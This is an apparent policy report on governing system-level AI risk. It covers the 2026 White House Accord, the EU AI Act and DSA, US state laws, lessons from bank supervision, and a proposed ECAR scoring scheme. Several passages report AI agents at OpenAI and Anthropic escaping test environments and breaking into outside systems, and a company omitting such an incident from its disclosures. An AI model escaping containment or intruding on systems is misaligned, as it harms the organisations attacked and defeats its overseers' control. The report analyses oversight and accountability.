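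Anthropic's main reason is a good one, but it counts against leaving races to the developers.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

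The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their models, and hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would receive the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". They also quote the agreement as saying that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

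The original text set no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that will review compliance.

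Voluntary audits have some value. When six rivals hire auditors in the same month, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. A critical report would also make it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know about a problem. And a government will find it easier to require audits by law if the largest companies already do them.

Still, the Accord leaves large gaps. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The standards due in January are internal, so the six companies could adopt six different minimums.

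Even perfect compliance would not reduce system-level risks. If all six companies cut their testing to keep up with one another, each auditor could still correctly report that the company it audited had followed its own procedures. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself. On the day of the signing, Trump said there was no "second place" in the contest with China.

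A body run jointly by the developers could see more than six separate auditors could. Görgen writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set one up, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. One of its tasks would be to define how companies report incidents. If it also compared its members' test results, it could find faults that their models share, which no single developer can do.

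Görgen objects that companies that hid their own incidents would be writing the rules for reporting them. An industry body may be able to share information well, because that doesn't require rivals to punish one another. Setting limits on the race would be much harder, because the body's members would be deciding how far to restrain themselves, and developers outside the group could ignore its limits.

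### Which risks large companies mention

If companies are to manage system-level risks voluntarily, they should at least recognise that the risks exist. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900 recognised them. They searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any statement that one of the 24 risks from the Delphi study existed or mattered. A language model sorted the passages, and people checked the results.

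Of the 100 largest companies, 32 mentioned none of the risks. The experts' five most severe risks had very different results:

| Risk | Experts' chance of a catastrophe by 2030 | Largest 100 companies that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

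The two risks that no company mentioned, races and the concentration of power, come from the combined actions of many parties. Companies rarely mentioned other risks that matter for the system as a whole. Only 4% mentioned people losing control over decisions to AI, and 3% mentioned inequality and unemployment. By contrast, 41% mentioned discrimination, which a company can look for in its own products and be taken to court for.

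Of the 96 companies in the top 100 that deploy AI, only one mentioned the risks of many AI agents interacting. The Delphi panel had put much of the responsibility for these risks on businesses that deploy AI, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5.

A simple explanation is that companies report what could hurt their own finances. A bank's shareholders want to hear about AI-assisted fraud, but a race between AI developers may seem irrelevant to them. This explanation is less convincing for the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose models, including Google's parent company and Meta. None of them mentioned races in the documents that Saeri and colleagues examined.

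The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange and whose leaders often talk about races. Companies might also act on a risk without naming it, for example by keeping a second AI provider on standby, which would reduce the harm from a correlated failure. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported at least one safety measure, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so the study can't show which risks companies act on. This is discouraging for anyone trying to find out who is responsible for a system-level risk, because if a company says it has an AI ethics board but not which risks the board deals with, nobody can hold the board accountable for failing to manage a particular risk.

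### How to spot a commitment with no force

Vague or secret terms are the easiest sign to check. In August 2026 the White House had a separate voluntary scheme for testing new models, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had no plans to publish the rules. The scheme reportedly covers "state-of-the-art" models that pose a risk to national security, and lets the government see them up to 30 days before release. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. If a company skips the test, an outsider can't tell whether it broke a promise or its model wasn't covered.

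A company could also keep the promise without doing anything useful. Under the Accord, it could hire an auditor on 31 December and wait years for the first report. The Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme for voluntary reporting, has a similar weakness. Its revised questionnaire of May 2026 is more specific than the original, but Saeri and colleagues note that a company could still complete it without naming any risk it faces.

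A company may also promise only what it was going to do anyway. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the signatories of the Accord were already taking some of its steps or had previously committed to them. A decision that required a sacrifice, such as delaying a launch or withholding a model, is better evidence. The day before the Accord, OpenAI made such a sacrifice by halting the release of a new model over safety concerns. But if no written rule required the halt, OpenAI would break no promise by going ahead with a release the next time.

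A company that chooses which failures to disclose, when and to whom, can make almost any commitment look as if it is working. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, and told the government on 10 September. Görgen reports that OpenAI then left the case out of a list of incidents it published with its own reporting rules.

Old versions of a company's policy can reveal more than the current one because they show whether the company loosened a rule shortly before it would have delayed a product. If it did, its remaining rules probably have the same weakness. A clause that lets the company loosen its safeguards in response to a rival deserves particular attention if the company alone decides when the clause applies.

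The Accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, promised "consequences" for companies that break it but didn't say what they would be.

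## Legal duties on individual AI providers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the fullest attempt so far to make the safety of the most capable AI models a legal duty. Its rules for these models apply to any company that offers them in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. A company that ignores the Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, whereas one that ignores the White House Accord risks bad publicity and perhaps criticism from politicians.

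### What the AI Act counts as systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply only to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced ones. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale from the developer to the products that contain the model and the people who use them.

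A developer can't tell from that definition whether its own model qualifies, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue when it notifies that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Reach is one of the criteria, and the Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the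 model.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the developers of these models four duties:

- **Testing:** evaluate the model by recognised methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- **Risk reduction:** assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
- **Incident reports:** tell the Commission's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay.
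- **Security:** protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The second duty is broad enough to require a developer to consider what would happen if half of Europe's hospitals relied on its model. The developer can count its own customers, but it usually can't find out how many other hospitals rely on a rival's model with the same flaw.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission presumes that a developer that follows the Code complies with the parts of the Act the Code covers. Other developers have to prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

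A signatory to the Code has to write down in advance how much risk it will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries.

Every signatory of the Code must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This common list can reduce some differences between companies' own policies. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its policy in April 2025, but it must still assess harmful manipulation under the Code.

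A developer must decide for itself whether any risk beyond the four the Code specifies is systemic. Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers will consider discrimination, hallucinations or environmental damage in practice. The Code lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, but each signatory can study only its own system's part in them.

### Powers since August 2026

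The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to answer an information request, according to The Next Web.

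The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. This is reasonable while everyone is still learning what the rules mean, but it also suits an office that is short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

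Even so, unlike any voluntary scheme, the AI Office can order a company to fix a dangerous model, whether or not a rival has agreed to fix its own.

### Platforms that judge their own share of a harm

The EU had already tried a similar approach on social media. The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each has to assess the risks its service poses at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature that could greatly affect them. The law lists four areas:

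- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a large platform company must reduce the systemic risks it finds, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. The DSA also gives a platform duties because of how many people it reaches, even if its technology is simple.

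But one company's share of a social harm is hard to judge. Suppose a teenager spends an hour a day on each of four apps, and loses sleep because four hours is too much. Each company can say that an hour a day is harmless, and that without its app the teenager would spend the hour on the other three. Both statements may be true, so four honest assessments could conclude that no app causes the lost sleep.

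The platforms published their first assessments in November 2024. A coalition of civil-society groups reviewed them in March 2025 and found that they focused much more on what users post than on the platforms' own design, and offered little evidence that the companies' countermeasures worked. A platform can count the posts it removes more easily than it can measure how an endless feed affects sleep, and it earns money from the feed.

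Better data wouldn't settle every disagreement about a platform's risks. A computer scientist, a sociologist and a lawyer can each describe those risks by sound methods and reach incompatible results, and neither the platform nor the regulator has a principled way to choose between them. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, cited by Hacker and colleagues, call this a convergence problem.

The Commission's cases have dealt with simpler failings. In July 2025 it reached the preliminary view that the shopping site Temu had based its assessment on general information about the industry instead of evidence from its own marketplace. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed the effects of features such as infinite scrolling, and had disregarded warning signs such as how long children use the app at night. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December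 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to outside researchers, and did not concern X's assessment of social harms.

The law worked quickest when the problem was a single feature. In April 2024 the Commission objected that TikTok had launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. By August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU. A company's duty to assess its own service therefore seems most useful when a harm comes from something the company can switch off, and less useful when it comes from a teenager's use of four apps together.

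The DSA requires a board of national regulators to read the assessments together and, working with the Commission, report each year on the most prominent and recurrent risks across the large platforms. The board published its first report in November 2025. It can point out that every platform has overlooked sleep, but it can't set a limit for all four apps combined. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't require even a joint report.

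### Should only the most advanced models count?

Much of Hacker and colleagues' criticism of the AI Act concerns one word in its definition. A systemic risk must be *specific* to high-impact capabilities, which they say could mean three things:

1. The whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks, exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude most risks, because older models pose them too.
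2. The most advanced models make the risk considerably more likely or more serious.
3. The risk comes from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if ordinary models have it as well. Producing text would qualify, which would bring in hallucinations and discrimination.

They would prefer the third reading, but conclude that the second fits the law and the Commission's guidelines best.

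If an old model and a new one are equally biased against women in hiring, the bias isn't specific to the new model. On the second reading, it therefore isn't a systemic risk, even if half of Europe's employers use the new model. Image generators well behind the frontier have also produced sexualised pictures of real people, so that harm isn't specific to the most advanced models either. And because the definition refers to the most advanced models, a model can lose its systemic status when better ones appear, even if it is no safer and people use it just as before.

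The definition's worst consequence for system-level risks is that it leaves out interactions between models. The AI Act addresses the capabilities of one model at a time, whereas Hacker and colleagues point out that finance researchers study the connections between institutions. Two ordinary trading models that sell at the same moment could do more damage than a highly capable model that few people use.

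The best defence of the Act's approach is that a legal duty needs a specific party to carry it out. If ten developers' models and a hundred banks together made a market unstable, and all 110 firms had a duty to prevent this, each could wait for the others to act. A duty on the developer of a particular model at least makes clear who must act.

The trigger is also easy to measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that companies plan their computing power well before they train a large model. A developer can therefore know in advance that the duties will apply. Nobody could similarly forecast how its model will interact with products that don't exist yet. For some dangers, such as help with a new biological weapon, regulators are right to start with the most capable models.

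The threshold is out of date because the leading models now use far more computing power. David Sacks made this point about the same threshold in Anthropic's bill. The Act's recitals say that the threshold should change with the technology. The European Commission also counts models that aren't among the most advanced but have "an equivalent impact". This weakens the criticism, but only for models that the Commission designates.

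Hacker and colleagues accept most of the practical argument. They would let the law limit the duties to certain models, for instance by computing power or company size, but the law would state this limit openly as a policy choice and define systemic risk separately. That is a better design, because the developer of a widely used hiring model could no longer disregard the model's bias on the ground that older models had it too. But a wider definition would only give each developer more risks to look for in its own model, so the two trading models could still pass.

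### One false rumour under both laws

Suppose a bank announces that it is closing its old mobile app. Three popular chatbots from three developers misread the announcement and tell people that the bank has frozen withdrawals. Customers check one chatbot against another and get the same answer. They post the claim on a platform with 60 million users in the EU, its recommendation system spreads the posts, and thousands of people rush to move their savings.

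All three models are above the AI Act's threshold, so each developer has duties under Article 55. But false statements aren't among the Code's four risks, and because older models also produce them, they may not count as a systemic risk at all.

A careful developer might assess the danger anyway and find that its model misreads 1% of such announcements. It might accept this error rate because a customer can consult a second chatbot. But the second chatbot is a much weaker check if it tends to misread the same announcements. To find out whether it does, the developer would have to test its rivals' models as well as its own, which Article 55 doesn't require. All three developers could therefore obey the law in full without checking for shared errors.

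The platform has to consider how its recommendation system spreads harmful falsehoods. A bank run isn't clearly one of the risks the DSA lists, although it might count as a threat to public security. Even if it does, the platform is responsible only for its own service. The platform could slow the spread of posts about the rumour, but many customers would have heard it in a private conversation with a chatbot.

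If the platform ran one of the chatbots itself, the two laws would overlap. A recital of the AI Act presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the Act's obligations if the platform complies with the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that neither law alone deals adequately with such combinations. The Commission nonetheless opened a DSA investigation in January 2026 into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform. It could investigate X over this because one company controlled both Grok and the platform. No company controls all three chatbots and the platform in the rumour case.

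If the developers reported the error afterwards, the AI Office might be the first to have all three reports. Its founding decision gives it the task of watching for unforeseen risks from general-purpose models, which an energetic official could take to include shared mistakes. But no one has a duty to test for such mistakes before the rumour starts.

### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, Congress has left most regulation of AI providers to the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. These companies must publish a safety framework, similar to the frontier safety policies many of them already had, and can face a penalty if they don't follow it.

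| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute that triggers the rules** | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

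The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. A $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, whereas the EU could fine the same developer $1.5 billion. The state laws may still influence such a company through publicity and lawsuits. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could give officials information that a company would rather withhold.

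Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Unlike the audits under the White House Accord, these are required by law, but an auditor who examines one company will still have no reason to check whether others have the same faults.

California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most system-level harms. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The false rumour about the bank would not qualify even if it cost $2 billion. A gradual loss of skill among doctors would not qualify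 either, because it does not arise from a single incident.

Two state offices do have to look across companies. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report. The summary is anonymous, so a hospital reading it won't learn whether its supplier had a problem, but the office will see every report and could notice a pattern. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, to oversee large developers and report each year. Both offices will learn mostly about failures that have already happened, and neither can tell hospitals or banks to spread their business across different models.

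President Trump and his allies want federal law to override state rules like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so whether these laws remain in force depends on judges and Congress.

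Supporters of a federal override of state laws argue that a company can't sensibly build one model under 50 sets of rules, and that a single large state shouldn't set policy for the country. Opponents reply that Congress would be removing the only binding rules without replacing them. The supporters have a good point about system-level risks, because the effects of an outage or a race cross state lines. That is a reason for a federal law with its own duties. An override without such duties would save companies some paperwork but leave fewer officials with information about the sector.

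### Does the AI Act apply before release?

The first serious test of the AI Act concerns models that had not been released. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

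*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing their replies to its questions, which included whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

The companies may have a strong legal defence. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, describes this as a structural gap, because the agent that broke into Hugging Face came from the pre-release stage. On this reading, a developer has no duties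 until it launches a product, even if its model has already attacked someone.

The Commission can point out that Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's *development*, and that a developer may have to notify the Commission about a model before it has finished training it. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and so never covers a pure research model.

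The preamble to the EU AI Act can be cited both for and against applying the Act's obligations to unreleased models. According to Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the next sentence excludes models that a developer uses solely for research before release.

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so a court may not want to extend it to an agent that escapes and breaks into a real company, even though the agent acted in the real world.

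The argument for applying the Act is stronger when a company uses an unreleased model for work, such as writing code for its products for six months, than when it only tests the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the rules can cover a model used internally if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, notes that some uncertainty remains even then, because the relevant article mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service.

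Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the EU AI Act. According to OpenAI, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model for internal use only. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report that incident but may not require reports of similar ones in future.

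The wording seems to favour companies that run a model purely as a test. That is a poor result for a law about large-scale danger, since a powerful model can do harm on the day it first runs. An exemption for research makes sense for a university group whose experiment stays on its own computers, but much less for a developer whose experiment reaches other people's computers. The EU could amend the Act to end the exemption at that point.

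The American state laws come a little closer to covering this stage. Huxiu notes that California's law counts the computing power a developer uses to retrain a model, and that the Illinois law explicitly covers development. The main publication duties in both laws still begin with deployment, but developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally.

Even a successful case against OpenAI or Anthropic would address only how that company contained its own agents. The AI Office could learn more from its information requests. Huxiu reports that the office sent them to more than 30 developers in August, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said they cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. By comparing the answers, officials could see whether many developers rely on the same weak test environment, which no developer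 could discover alone. But they might have trouble sharing a warning, because Article 55 requires them to keep each company's trade secrets confidential.

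## A supervisor for the whole AI sector

The EU's AI Office can compare answers from more than 30 developers, but it has to use its powers on one company at a time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors similarly checked each bank individually and largely assumed that the financial system would be sound if each bank was.

### What bank supervisors learned in 2008

Suppose ten banks each own assets worth 100 and have borrowed 95 to pay for them. The difference of 5 is the bank's capital, and the rules require capital of at least 5% of assets. Each bank then loses 1. With assets of 99 and capital of 4, it can keep assets of only 80, so it sells 19 and repays some of its debt. The supervisor of any one bank would approve. But the ten banks are now trying to sell 190 at once, and if this pushes down the price of their remaining assets by 5%, each loses another 4 and has no capital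 left.

The danger depends on how many banks own the same assets, which an inspector can't learn by examining one bank. *Microprudential* supervision covers the soundness of each firm, and *macroprudential* supervision covers the stability of the whole sector. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that in 2008 nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, in which banks bundled loans such as risky mortgages and sold slices of the bundles. Firms and agencies each held some of the data and shared little of it.

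Risk can also build up while everything is going well. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) describes how lenders relax their terms after a long calm. Each decision makes sense while conditions stay good, but together they leave the system vulnerable. Similarly, a hospital might drop its second AI provider after two years without an outage, and the danger is far greater if every hospital does the same.

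Supervising a whole sector is harder than supervising a firm. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis one year in 43. Each crisis differs in its details, so supervisors often learn only afterwards which data they needed. Spending on a danger that may be decades away is also hard to justify, and lobbyists can weaken the rules in the meantime.

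### Directing, designating and warning

After the 2008 crisis, the UK, the US and the EU each set up a body to watch the whole financial system, but gave them very different powers.

The UK's Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, can give binding directions to the country's two main financial regulators. It can use only tools that Parliament has approved, such as limits on mortgage lending, and it can't single out a firm. Every quarter, it also sets how much extra capital banks must hold, raising the requirement as risks build up and lowering it in a crisis. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, it cut this requirement to zero so that banks could keep lending.

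On other matters the committee makes recommendations, and the two regulators must either follow them or explain why they haven't. In June 2014 it recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of their new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above. One such loan may be safe, so the limit applies to their share of new mortgages. A health regulator could similarly let any hospital use the most popular AI model for reading scans, but require a tested fallback once more than a third of hospitals relied on it.

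The committee judged that its recommendation and other measures were enough, so it has never used its power of direction over mortgages. Regulators may also take a body's advice more seriously if that body could later give an order. But the committee can miss risks outside the firms it knows best. In September 2022 it had to recommend that the Bank step in to calm the market for UK government bonds, after funds used by pension schemes ran into trouble. It did not recommend that the pensions regulator have a permanent remit to consider financial stability until the following March.

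The European Systemic Risk Board can only issue warnings and recommendations. It can address them to governments, regulators or the European Commission, and then checks whether they have acted or explained why they haven't, according to the ESRB's *Recommendations*. The board has no binding powers over its members, but publishing a recommendation can put pressure on the recipient, according to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*.

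Warnings sometimes work. Before the UK left the EU, the Financial Policy Committee kept a public checklist of what governments and firms still had to do to avoid disruption. A checklist like this helps when everyone wants to solve a problem but nobody has listed what needs doing in one place. It is much less useful in a race between AI developers, who already know about the danger and race anyway. Bennett and colleagues write that the years before 2008 showed warnings aren't always enough.

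### How the US council lost every firm it had designated

The Treasury secretary chairs the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the financial regulators. If two-thirds of its members, including the secretary, vote in favor, the council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter rules. Congress created this power in 2010 because companies such as the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had spread the 2008 financial crisis, and no regulator had effectively supervised each company as a whole.

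The council has designated four companies. All of them later lost the designation, as Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* and American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label* recount:

| Company | How it lost the designation | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| **GE Capital** | The council removed it in June 2016 | It had sold $272 billion of assets since 2012 |
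| **AIG** | The council removed it in September 2017 | Its assets had halved since 2007, mostly before the designation |
| **MetLife** | It won in court in March 2016 | It moved about $220 billion of assets to a new company, but only in 2017 |
| **Prudential** | The council removed it in October 2018 | It had grown, but had less debt relative to its size and less exposure to the largest banks |

MetLife sued in January 2015, weeks after its designation. It argued that the council had studied what would happen if MetLife failed but not how likely it was to fail. The court agreed, and also faulted the council for not considering the financial impact of its decision, according to American Banker's *FSOC gives up effort to designate MetLife as SIFI*. The Obama administration appealed. Under the next president, MetLife and the council jointly asked to end the appeal, and the appeals court dismissed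 it on 23 January 2018, as Regulation Tomorrow's *MetLife SIFI lawsuit dismissed FSOC designation process may change* (2018) reports.

The companies had good reason to fight designation. *The Last SIFI* cites Prudential's estimate of $135 million a year in extra compliance costs, and the companies complained that undesignated competitors didn't have to pay such costs. GE Capital's break-up suggests that designation can also push a company to become less dangerous, although a company may have other reasons to sell assets.

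In 2019 the council made designation harder. Before designating a company, it would first try to deal with the risky activity across the whole market, then do a cost-benefit analysis, and assess how likely the company was to get into serious trouble. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed all three steps. The council argued that waiting for other regulators would take too long, that nobody could reliably estimate the benefits of preventing an unpredictable crisis, and that a finding that a company was likely to fail could itself start a run on it.

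In March 2026 the council proposed bringing back the three steps. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would also set a higher threshold for what counts as a threat. A threat would have to be able to do "severe damage" to the broader economy, whereas the 2023 approach required only that it be able to "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy. The council would also consider whether regulation was endangering stability by holding back growth. On 15 July it was still working on the final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

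MetLife had a point about likelihood. If two companies would do equal damage by failing, a supervisor should spend more time on the one more likely to fail. But the council's answer also makes sense for banks and insurers, whose customers might rush to withdraw their money. An AI developer's customers can't start a run in the same way, so an AI supervisor could discuss the chance of failure more openly, though it would have even less evidence for estimating that chance.

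The rules don't fully explain the council's inactivity, because it designated no company under the looser 2023 version either. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported in March 2026 that the council had made no designation for more than a decade. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the financial agencies, found that the committee responsible for designations didn't meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that no company had been under consideration for designation. The inspectors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks, and suggested changing the charter.

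### A clearinghouse and safety buffers for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts these ideas to AI. Its proposal covers models that developers use internally, including for research and testing, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

The first part is a government clearinghouse. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send it reports of dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden faults in a model's training. Staff would rank the reports by severity and pass each to the group of defenders responsible for that type of threat: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance how to respond, such as by cutting a model off from the network. Developers' staff could take part, except in cases about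 their employer. If a trick for getting around safeguards worked on two companies' models in the same period, the clearinghouse could warn the other companies.

In the second part, developers would have to maintain safety buffers, such as more testing, outside audits and limits on what a model can do, with larger buffers for riskier models. Laboratories whose failure could damage the whole AI ecosystem would become "Systemically Important AI Institutions" and face the strictest rules, whichever model they used.

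The buffers would also grow when the whole sector was advancing quickly and shrink when it slowed down. This part of the proposal deals with races, since all the leading developers would have to tighten their safeguards at the same time.

### Scoring one model

To set the buffers, Mehta proposes a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

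ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, or freedom to act, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the sector. *R* is its reach, on the same scale, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

The paper's appendix scores an imaginary Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It can use many tools and work on long tasks, but it can't put code into service by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Few people use it, but it writes code into a system that feeds the company's products, so its reach is 0.15. The result is

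3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X seems to fall below it. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can access. Evaluators therefore put its autonomy somewhere between 0.55 and 0.85, and its reach between 0.10 and 0.25. The rule is to use the upper ends:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵.

Model X is now in the strictest tier, which gives the laboratory a reason to disclose more. But full details of the model's tools might not be enough, because even if they confirmed an autonomy of 0.70, the upper figure for reach would still give 5.25 × 10²⁵.

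A model in this tier also needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of safety testing. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has good access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The laboratory's own staff** | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| **Outside contractors** | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| **A government institute** | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
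| **Total** | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model is 412 hours short of the required total. The government institute could close the gap with another 1,030 hours at its present level of access, or 412 with full access. The laboratory could also close it with 1,373 more hours from its own staff, so the model could reach the total without any further outside scrutiny.

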